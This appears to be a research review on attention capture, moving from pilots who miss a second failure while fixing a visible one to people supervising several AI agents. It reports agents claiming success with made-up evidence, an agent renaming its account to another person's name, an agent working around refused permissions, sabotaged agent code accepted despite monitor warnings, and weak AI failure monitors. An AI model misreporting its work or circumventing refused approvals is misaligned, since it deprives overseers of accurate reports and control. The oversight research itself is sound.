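A delay alone is weak evidence of whether someone missed a signal or noticed it and postponed responding. Someone who missed it may look up when the repair is finished, which is also when someone who had postponed responding would turn to it. Meij avoided this problem by having people click on each fire as they detected it.

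Recall is also an imperfect measure of whether someone saw a second failure. A pilot who glances at a strange reading and blames the gauge may have forgotten it an hour later, and an interviewer then can't distinguish that pilot from one who never saw it. An experimenter can pause the simulator and ask, but people then learn from the question what to watch for.

Changing the situation and seeing who responds is often more informative. A stronger signal should help people who have not perceived the failure, although inattentional deafness can make them miss even a clear alarm. People who have misread the failure need evidence that their diagnosis cannot explain. Higher stakes should mainly affect people who are putting off dealing with the failure, because people who are unaware of it cannot weigh its stakes. Two of the experiments already described fit this pattern. Pilots were no more likely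 to notice a severe storm than a mild one, whereas Meij's participants left the first fire more readily when switching was obviously worthwhile.

### How often pilots miss unexpected events

The best figures on frequency come from simulators. In *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) define an off-nominal event as a very rare departure from normal flight, such as an engine failure or a vehicle on the runway. They searched aviation journals and conference proceedings and found 35 studies that used a reasonably realistic simulator, included an unexpected event, described it in enough detail, and reported either how many pilots detected it or how long they took.

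A fuller journal article by Wickens and colleagues gives the number of studies as 34 and bases its main results on the 25 that they could classify. They added up the events from all the studies instead of averaging each study's miss rate, so larger studies counted for more. Overall, pilots missed 32% of the events.

The researchers called an event truly surprising if it was the first or only abnormal event in the experiment, such as one on the last landing after a series without trouble. They called it unexpected if something else had already gone wrong.

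| Share of events missed | Truly surprising | Merely unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| In the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

Pilots were much better at noticing a later failure outside the window than the first one. This seems to count against attention capture, but the analysis did not sort the studies by whether pilots were still working on the earlier problem. A pilot who has dealt with one failure and suspects there may be more is in a very different position from one who is still working on a jammed lamp lens.

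The figures for cockpit events are more relevant to people who supervise through displays, and they show no effect from an earlier failure. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that other differences between the studies had masked an effect.

The two publications also report opposite results for location. The conference paper gives a higher miss rate for events outside the cockpit (55%) than for those inside it (19%), while the journal article gives a lower one (an average of 29% outside and 39% inside). The journal article has the more detailed breakdown, but neither is strong evidence about where to put a warning.

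Miss rates also varied with the phase of flight. They were 20% while taxiing, 39% on approach and 47% in cruise. The rate for departures was 50%, but it came from one study of eight pilots. Wickens and colleagues think pilots are more alert near an airport, where they expect more to happen.

These percentages apply only when an event occurs, which is extremely rare on ordinary flights. Few of the studies reported how long detection took, so the analysis cannot show whether the pilots who noticed an event did so in time.

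### What accident and incident files can show

Figures from accident investigations are higher. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 and found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of them (84%). This category is much broader than attention capture because it includes cases where one pilot failed to catch another's mistake, whether or not a fault had distracted them.

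NASA researchers later searched the NTSB's reports on accidents attributed to crew error for something closer to capture. They concluded that nearly half of the accidents involved lapses of attention linked to interruptions, distractions or preoccupation with one task at the expense of another. In one, the crew of a DC-9 were so occupied with an unstable approach that they did not notice the landing gear was still up. The researchers also studied 107 confidential incident reports in which tasks had competed for a crew's attention, and counted 21 types of routine task among them. Because they selected the reports for their competing tasks, the sample does not show how common such incidents are.

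A more basic problem is that accident files leave out the crews who handled both failures. Suppose 1,000 crews each face both a visible fault and a developing failure. Fifty miss the developing failure, and one in five of those crashes, which makes 10 accidents. The other 950 notice it, but about one in 500 crashes anyway, which adds roughly two. Investigators would find a missed failure in 10 of 12 accidents, or 83%, although only 5% of crews had missed one. These numbers are invented, but they show that a figure like the NTSB's could occur even if crews nearly always notice the developing failure.

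Incident reports have a different bias. Pilots can only report problems they eventually discovered, so the reports leave out crews who landed safely without ever noticing a failure, and crews who blamed a true reading on a faulty gauge and never learned otherwise. This affects Jones and Endsley's finding that most losses of situation awareness began with a failure to perceive something. Their study used 143 incidents reported between 1986 and 1992, according to *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on complacency. The study is useful evidence about what goes wrong in reported incidents, but not about how often crews miss things.

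Researchers cannot use either kind of file to calculate how often crews miss a developing failure while working on another fault, because neither contains a count of all flights on which both problems occurred, including the uneventful ones.

### A fuel leak behind a computer fault

Simulator studies avoid this selection problem because the experimenter sees every crew, including those who do well. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) put ten pairs of working A330 pilots in a situation much like that of Air Transat Flight 236. They told the pilots only that it was an observation study.

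In the scenario, a flight was crossing the Atlantic with one of its two fuel-management computers already out of service. The crew then lost automatic fuel management altogether. The aircraft also had a less visible fault, a fuel leak of 1.5 kilograms a second, or about 5.4 tons an hour. Each session ended when the crew had taken their diagnosis about as far as they could and announced where they would divert. The researchers then calculated how much fuel the crew would have had left on landing.

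The best crew would have landed with about 4.5 tons of fuel, while the worst would have had half a ton too little to reach the airport. Crews lost between 41% and 94% of the fuel at risk through the leak.

Some pilots waited for further warnings and expected the faulty automation to keep helping them. Others assumed the computer was to blame, or fixed on a wrong diagnosis. These pilots were already investigating the fuel system, so they were looking in roughly the right place. That fits the third account better than the first. Postponement hardly applies, because they did not yet know there was a separate problem to postpone.

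However, the researchers deliberately made the leak large enough to notice, so the experiment cannot show how often crews would overlook a smaller one. They also don't report how many crews made each error. They ranked the crews by performance and looked at what changed from one to the next to decide which behavior mattered. With ten crews, this is a reasonable way to form hypotheses but a weak way to test them.

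### Complacency without capture

People may handle a second failure badly because they are complacent about automation rather than because of the first failure. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) trained people to run a simulated industrial process with a diagnostic aid. Some received instructions meant to make them more attentive. After several routine faults, a fault occurred just as the aid failed, and another failure soon followed.

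Diagnosis and management suffered significantly at the first of these two failures, when no earlier failure could have held people's attention. Complacency would have this effect. The instructions made comparatively little difference, which fits the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that instructions and training do not prevent people from relying too readily on decision aids.

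In a related experiment, described in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues had 49 people keep the oxygen and nitrogen in a simulated spacecraft within safe limits. The participants' diagnostic aid was correct at first, then gave a wrong diagnosis, and then became unavailable.

| | Aid correct | Aid wrong | Aid unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
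| Share of repairs that were correct | 89% | 17% | 66% |
| Time the gas was out of range | 85 seconds | 177 seconds | 130 seconds |

A conspicuous alarm announced every fault, and people started responding in just under seven seconds on average, with no significant difference between the three situations. So people knew that something was wrong, but they made the wrong repair even though their training had covered the need to verify the aid's advice.

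Half the participants did this task at 5 a.m. and half at 5 p.m. The afternoon group checked the wrong advice no more thoroughly than correct advice. The early-morning group made more checks, but their repairs were not significantly more accurate. So checking more may not be enough if people don't know which check would expose the error. The same problem came up in the medical study of wrong initial diagnoses.

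Performance recovered when the aid was unavailable, but this is not good evidence against capture, because the faults came in separate blocks of the same session and nobody was still working on one when the next began. People without advice also cannot follow bad advice. For this reason, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish automation bias, an error triggered by incorrect advice, from complacency, an error revealed when advice is missing.

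People may learn a rather narrow lesson from experiencing one failure. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) studied 24 people who used a system that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Those who experienced missed alarms in training became less complacent about the alarms but not about the diagnoses.

### Who is more prone

People differ in how quickly they respond to a second failure. For *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (2016), Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center had 85 people monitor automated aircraft functions and tested their sustained attention and working memory (the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds). They reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better test scores reacted slightly faster to the first failure, and their advantage was larger for the second.

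*Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a press release about the study, reports that the participants were students and that the autopilot failed before the engine did. Part of the delay may therefore be due to the kind of failure rather than the order in which the failures occurred.

Jipp's result seems to conflict with Meij's, since Meij traced lockup to a bias and not to limited mental capacity. But Jipp's reaction times include the time needed to notice the failure, while Meij looked at what people did about a fire they had already detected. The two results would fit together if limited capacity slows noticing and bias then keeps people on the first job, although neither experiment tested this.

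The evidence on pilots is less direct. Jipp, Möhlenbrink and colleagues (2011), in *Does Cognitive Lockup Depend on the Situation, on the Person*, had pilots fly two approaches in a cockpit simulator. On each, an autopilot failed and then the runway changed. When these events came later, leaving less time to prepare, the pilots strayed further from the route, which the researchers took as a sign of lockup. The size of this effect depended partly on the pilot.

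Straying from a route is a poor measure of lockup, because a pilot who switches tasks promptly may still fly badly when rushed. Even so, the result is consistent with the other study of pilots, *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup*, and not with the shipboard fire experiment.

Experience does not clearly protect crews from missing a second failure. Mohrmann and colleagues saw more overreliance on automation and checklists among pilots with less A330 experience, but they could not attribute the overall differences between crews to experience, rank or crew pairing.

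### Which account fits which case

The perceptual account fits best when the developing failure gives a weak or brief signal and is unrelated to the visible fault, as on Flight 401. The laboratory evidence for this account is strong for rare events in general, but weaker for people who are busy with a repair.

Experiments give good evidence that people postpone dealing with a second problem when it is obvious, they understand what it requires, and the first job is nearly done. The shipboard fires met all of these conditions. The accidents examined here provide much less evidence of postponement, perhaps because failures in real systems are rarely so obvious. Continued unstable approaches are the most promising example, but it is often unclear whether the pilots recognized the problem.

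Misreading is the most likely explanation when the two problems share symptoms, or when a faulty computer gives people a reason to doubt their instruments. Three Mile Island, the simulated A330 leak and Flight 236 after its imbalance message are examples. Poor alarm design can contribute in any of these cases, and it is the leading explanation when alarms arrive faster than anyone could read them, as at Milford Haven.

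## Does supervising AI produce the same error? Three answers

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out a task of many steps with little human input between them. One person can start several agents and supervise them together. The supervisor's dashboard shows each agent's status (running, waiting or finished), alerts, requests for approval and a log of its actions.

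Suppose a developer at an online shop supervises six agents. One is changing the checkout page when a test fails, which turns the agent's status red. The developer spends the next 20 minutes looking for the cause. Meanwhile, another agent is merging duplicate customer records. It treats any two customers with the same name and postcode as one person, so it also merges the records of fathers and sons who share a name. Its status stays green. When it asks for permission to delete the "duplicates", the developer glances at its tidy summary, approves, and goes back to the test.

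The failing test is the visible fault, and the damage to the customer data is the developing failure. The story resembles Flight 401, but the failing test may not be why the damage was missed. Research on automation and AI agents supports three different answers: supervising agents makes attention capture worse, a visible failure makes people more careful, and the main danger is errors that never raise an alert.

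### More agents, more text, less understanding

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current AI agents undermine effective oversight. Supervisors have to get their own work done with the agents while also granting permissions, judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and foreseeing its possible consequences. Agents produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can review them. They also ask for approval so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

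As an invented example, if each of the six agents takes an action every ten seconds, the developer faces 36 actions a minute. At five seconds per action, a person can read 12 of them, or a third. If the failing test takes up four-fifths of the developer's time, the developer can read only 2.4 a minute, or about 7%. The test makes things much worse, but two-thirds of the actions were already going unread before it failed, because of overload rather than attention capture.

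Supervisors also know less about agents than pilots know about aircraft. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that an agent decides what to do while it is running, so nobody can inspect its exact course of action beforehand. It also acts between human checks. By the time someone notices a problem, the decisions that caused it may be long past.

A failing agent may also give its supervisor a lot to watch. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. In 24% of them, the agent recognized that something was wrong but mostly kept trying to fix the wrong problem. These attempts continued for a median of 21 steps after the run could no longer be recovered. A supervisor who followed them would have less time for other agents, though the study did not include supervisors.

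This answer is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues draw on older automation research, studies of AI users and people's accounts of their own work. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize. That is a good reason to expect oversight to be hard, but it does not show that one agent's visible fault makes people miss another agent's error.

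### A visible failure can break the routine

A failure may also remind people that agents make mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed someone who said that catching an AI citing a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In their later experiment with a coding agent, people readily identified visible failures but often missed silent defects, which trigger no alert and pass the visible checks.

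The best evidence that one failure makes people more careful about the next comes from an older study. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on and an automated aid offered a diagnosis. The students could check the diagnosis against the relevant readings before they ordered a repair.

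In one experiment, 88 students used the aid. For half of them, its first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| | Followed the wrong diagnosis at the end |
|---|---|
| Aid had been wrong at the start | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
| Aid had always been right | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |

The early failure also had a lasting effect on how much students checked. In the longer sessions, trust in the aid fell sharply after its first mistake and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But these students kept checking about 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not seen the aid fail.

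This supports the idea that failures teach people to check. But the students had finished with the first failure before the second began, and both came from the same aid. The developer in the example is still working on the test when the next error occurs, and that error comes from a different agent. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggested that people may learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail.

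A mistake by one agent is often a reason to suspect the other five, for example if all six run on the same AI model or share the same faulty instructions. But the developer needs time to act on that suspicion. After a visible failure, the developer might check the failed agent more closely and the others less often until the repair is done, and then check all six more closely.

### Most errors may come without an alert

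A third possibility is that the failing test made little difference. If the test had passed, the developer might still have approved the deletion after seeing a green status and a tidy summary. The cause would then be complacency, and following the agent's bad advice would also be automation bias.

Manzey and colleagues measured this kind of error in their other experiment, on 56 students. Forty-two had the aid, and 14 diagnosed faults themselves. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis.

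Even so, 18 of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis. The share ranged from 36% to 50% across three versions of the aid, but the differences were not statistically significant. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The fault was not especially difficult, and nobody was still working on an earlier fault.

Eleven of the 18 students who went wrong had opened every reading they needed to expose the aid's mistake. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

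To find out why, the researchers stopped the experiment with 88 students straight after the final diagnosis and asked what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the wrong advice. Five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not report them correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness. The result also fits the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which treats complacency and most automation bias as effects of how people direct their attention.

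A longer record of success did not clearly make students more likely to follow the aid's wrong advice. Among those who had never seen it fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20, a difference that was not significant. A few hours in a laboratory may be too short for complacency to build up as it might over months at work.

Recent studies suggest that AI agents' errors often occur without visible warning. Zhao and colleagues reviewed failed runs to find the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

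| | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point of no recovery | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In one run, an agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when it tried to save its work. The median gap between a decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, even shorter than the table suggests.

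The agents in this study used models from 2025, but newer ones also overlook their mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, on software that changes in stages. After a failed stage, the agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases. They also tended to stop once their own tests passed, although passing those tests was a poor indicator of whether the software would pass the hidden tests.

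The log may contain evidence of an error even when no agent acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The errors typically entered about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI system labeled the runs, and the researchers have not yet measured how well its labels agree with human ones, so the exact figures are provisional.

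A separate AI monitor could raise the missing alerts, but the one that Zhao and colleagues tested missed most failures. It read each run up to a certain point and classified whether the agent could still recover. It detected 18% of the unrecoverable cases when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements.

These studies show that many errors occur without anything prompting a supervisor to look. They don't show that supervisors are complacent, because a careful person might also miss an error buried in thousands of lines of text. They also don't rule out attention capture. If the only warning is a line in a log, someone busy with a failing test is even less likely to read it.

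### What a supervisor can do that a pilot cannot

Unlike an aircraft crew, who cannot stop in midair to fix a lamp, the developer can often pause the other five agents, deal with the test and then read what they did. Doing this after every failure would remove much of the danger of attention capture but would give up some of the speed that makes agents useful. The developer could also replay the merging agent's log to see where it went wrong, but only if something had made them suspect that agent.

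Pausing an agent does not undo what it has already done. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back.

They judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Almost none of the runs changed anything in a shared or outside system, so this sample can't be used to estimate how often agents do permanent damage. An agent that sends emails or makes payments could do such damage before anyone pauses it.

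Supervisors may also have to rely on an agent's own account of its work. An altimeter measures air pressure independently of the autopilot, but an agent's summary comes from the system that may have made the mistake. Zhao and colleagues found that agents claimed success with made-up evidence in 26% of failed runs, usually after the run could no longer succeed. A record of the commands an agent ran is better evidence than its summary, but it takes longer to read.

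Pilots also have a standing rule to fly the aircraft first. Someone supervising agents has no single reading that always matters most. The developer has to work out whether the checkout page or the customer data is more urgent, and may need to understand both tasks to do so.

### What Article 14 expects of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it. They should also stay alert to automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the Act.

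These duties do not apply yet. According to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The article covers only high-risk systems, so it would probably not apply to the online shop's agents at all.

Its warning about automation bias is most relevant to errors that trigger no alert. A supervisor who knows about this bias may still neglect one agent while repairing another's work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The developer who approved the deletion is in much the same position, because they formally authorized an action they had no time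 to examine.

### Observations that would favor each answer

An experiment could compare the three answers by putting the same silent defect in one agent's work under three conditions. In the first, the other agents run normally. In the second, the supervisor is busy with another agent's visible failure. In the third, the supervisor has already dealt with that failure.

| Answer | Result that would favor it |
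|---|---|
| Supervising agents makes capture worse | People miss the defect most often while busy with the visible failure, and the effect grows with the number of agents |
| A visible failure helps | People miss the defect less often during or after the visible failure than when nothing has failed |
| Errors without alerts are the main danger | People often miss the defect in all three conditions, with little difference between them |

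The results could support more than one answer. If people missed the defect 60% of the time in normal running and 80% while busy with another failure, capture would add 20 percentage points to an already high miss rate. To see how much of the 60% came from too little checking, the researchers could tell another group that the work contained a defect. If that group nearly always found it, the others could have found it too. If the group that was told still often missed it, the defect was probably too hard to find in the time available, and blaming complacency would be a mistake.

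Recording which logs people opened would also help. Like eye tracking in a cockpit, it would show who could not have seen the evidence, but not whether the others had taken it in.

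## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

No published experiment seems to have tested whether one AI agent's visible failure makes a supervisor miss another agent's silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues came closest, testing whether people caught silent defects before and after dealing with a visible failure, but not while they were dealing with it. Other studies have looked at people who run several agents at once or approve an agent's actions one by one.

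### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues recruited 44 people who knew at least basic Python. They excluded six pilot participants and two people with incomplete sessions, then analyzed the results of the other 36, aged 19 to 35. Each participant did six short programming tasks, such as working out a member's bill or merging overlapping class times. Participants asked a coding agent to write the code, and could then read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. They could submit the code only once it passed automatic checks. The researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

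The researchers had planted the agent's mistakes. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment explained what was wrong. Each of the two rounds included one task of each kind, and between rounds participants saw how their first three solutions had really done.

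Participants resolved the defect in 28 of 71 silent-defect tasks (39%), excluding one task that produced no usable result. They resolved 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second.

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), they gave a 4 or a 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had resolved the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.1 when they resolved the defect and 3.5 when they missed it.

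Success varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 people resolved the defect in the billing task, but only one of 12 resolved the one in the class-times task, where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends as much on the defects the researchers chose as on the people looking for them. Programming skill seemed to help, since the seven advanced programmers resolved 57% and the six beginners 17%, but these groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

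### Where the checking broke down

The researchers followed each of the 71 tasks to see how far the participant got toward fixing the defect.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Defects missed since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent delivers code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Participant checks more than the required minimum | 65 | 6 |
| Checks something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 23 |
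| Produces evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognizes the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Resolves it | 26 | 4 |

Participants resolved two more defects without going through all these stages. According to the paper's text, they resolved both by reading and editing the code, but a caption attributes one to a generic check.

The billing task shows why checking was often not enough. The agent had to total a member's charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. Its code ignored refunds, so a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would come to $50 instead of zero. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily show the problem. Testing a cancelled charge was a sensible check, but it would not show the problem either, because the code handled cancelled charges correctly. The participant had to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

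In 29 of the 43 missed cases, the participant never checked anything specific to the task's requirements. Some people asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests, which helps only if the person understands what the tests leave out.

In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant. They may have explained it away, as the third account would predict, or looked at it without taking it in. The researchers recorded eye movements and analyzed how often and how far people's eyes moved. These measures did not reliably distinguish resolved defects from missed ones, and they could not show whether someone had looked at the faulty line.

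People did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but they recognized the defect in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second. In the second round, they chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better. Seeing their first-round scores may have helped. One participant, who had failed a task he thought he had done well, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". At work, people rarely get a list of the errors they missed, so the first-round rate is probably closer to ordinary practice.

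### After a visible failure

A visible failure might make people more suspicious of the agent's next piece of work. The results depended on how soon the silent defect followed.

| When the silent defect came | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Before that round's visible failure | 14 of 36 (38.9%) |
| Directly after it | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After it, with a correct task in between | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful, but that one success undid the effect. They call the evidence suggestive because the last group had only six participants. The tasks also differed between groups, but the gap between the last two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

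Overall, having seen a visible failure made no detectable difference. The paper reports that people resolved 38.9% of silent defects before the visible failure and 40% after it. (The last two rows of the table add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so the paper seems to have counted one task inconsistently.)

Fading vigilance also doesn't easily explain the drop to 9%. If the failure had only briefly made people more careful, they should have gone back to resolving about 39% of defects. A success might make people more complacent than they were at the start, but with only 11 tasks, the drop is at least as likely to be due to chance.

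The before-and-after comparison could also miss a lasting effect of seeing the agent fail. Each participant did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so half of the tasks counted as "before" the visible failure came in the second round, after the participant had already seen one in the first.

Manzey and colleagues did find a lasting effect in their life-support experiment, where students who had seen the aid fail kept checking through 20 correct diagnoses. Checking may have been easier for the students to keep up because they could repeat a familiar set of checks, while the programmers had to work out a new check for every task.

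None of this shows what happens while someone is still working on a visible failure. Participants had to get the failing checks to pass before they could move on, so the first problem was over when the next task began.

### Several tasks at once

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve employees of a large technology company supervise three tasks at the same time. The employees asked a *computer-use agent*, which operates a web browser on someone's behalf, to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect a website's tuna appetizers and compare ticket prices at an aquarium.

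The final result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium price task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart held only two.

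Participants may have missed some of these errors because they were watching another task. One participant happened to be looking at the right moment and caught a wrong assumption about where the visitors lived. But the study had no comparison group that ran one task at a time, so it can't show how much the multitasking mattered.

A second study compared three ways of summarizing what the agent had done. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart, 52% with a cited summary and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the formats may not account for the differences. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

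The researchers then built an interface around the list and tested it on 12 new people. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old interface and 37 of 48 with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface made them catch errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. It also made them more confident when they missed an error, rating their confidence 4.8 out of 7 on average instead of 3.6.

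That extra confidence may have come from the design, which showed a green check mark beside each requirement listed as met in the agent's own record, even if the record was wrong. The sample was too small to estimate the effect precisely, but the result is a reason for caution about dashboards that rely on an agent's account of its own work.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers about running several coding agents at once. Most worked with two to four agents. One participant reported occasionally missing alerts while absorbed in a single session. People most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, even though these needed an immediate response. Some found out only later that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

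These accounts describe something very like attention capture, but they are recollections, and the main problem the developers mentioned was an idle agent. An agent that has stopped to ask a question does less harm than one that carries on with a mistake.

Long and colleagues built a dashboard that showed each agent's progress and flagged those that needed attention. Sixteen developers used it for one 20-minute project and the kind of tools they normally used for another. With the dashboard, they completed 63% more work items per minute and ran about one more agent at their busiest. The dashboard did not significantly improve their sense of control or their sense of whether their interventions had worked.

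The experiment did not require anyone to review the code, so it cannot show whether people caught more errors or fewer. A dashboard can show that an agent has stopped, but an agent that keeps working and does the wrong thing looks the same as one doing its job.

Even explicit warnings may not stop people from accepting sabotaged code. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

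Attention may also narrow when there is only one agent to watch. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied agents on web pages designed to manipulate users, for example with a consent box already ticked. People watching an agent could stop it or take over. Their oversight helped avoid more of the manipulation, but Tang and colleagues report that it also came with attentional tunneling and a higher mental workload. The danger in this study came from the page, and nobody had a separate fault to repair.

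### How developers oversee agents at work

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves how much to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, most of whom used agents daily, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result, so much of their oversight happened before there was any error to notice.

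The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied found the agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The participants in the coding experiment who stopped at the required checks did the same. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which is reasonable when an error is easy to fix.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, who sought out experienced users. Less experienced people may well find oversight harder. Interviews, like pilots' incident reports, also can't show how many errors people missed.

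Experience seems to change how people supervise AI agents as well as how much. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which the AI company Anthropic analyzed usage data from its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. They seem to rely less on routine approvals and more on noticing that something looks wrong, which works only if the problem is visible.

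### Approval prompts

An agent's request for permission gives supervisors a chance to stop a harmful action, provided that they read it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

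The decline with repeated prompts fits fatigue or complacency better than attention capture. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over time.

Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product that replaces most prompts with an automated check. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, but that figure does not measure how often it would block safe ones. The testers also worked in a test environment, where approving a bad command would not damage anything they cared about, so people might be more careful with their own files.

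In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign of habit, but acknowledges that most commands are probably safe. People can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the contrast with plans is weaker evidence of habit than it looks.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns against reading repeated approval as trust, since people may approve out of habit or fatigue, or to get on with their work. When one interviewee did refuse several requests, the agent tried another approach. This workaround was harder to see than the requests, and the interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the limit.

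Some prompts give people little information for judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking each time. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorizes whatever the script contains. Like accident files, these reports leave out cases where someone read the prompt and prevented the damage.

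### What a test with both faults would need

Experiments in which people approve an AI agent's actions have mostly varied how the request reaches the user. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers one of four interfaces, which differed in what information they showed about the action or how they arranged it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares rules that people write in advance with approving each action and with automated review. To study attention capture, researchers would also have to vary what else the supervisor is dealing with when the request arrives.

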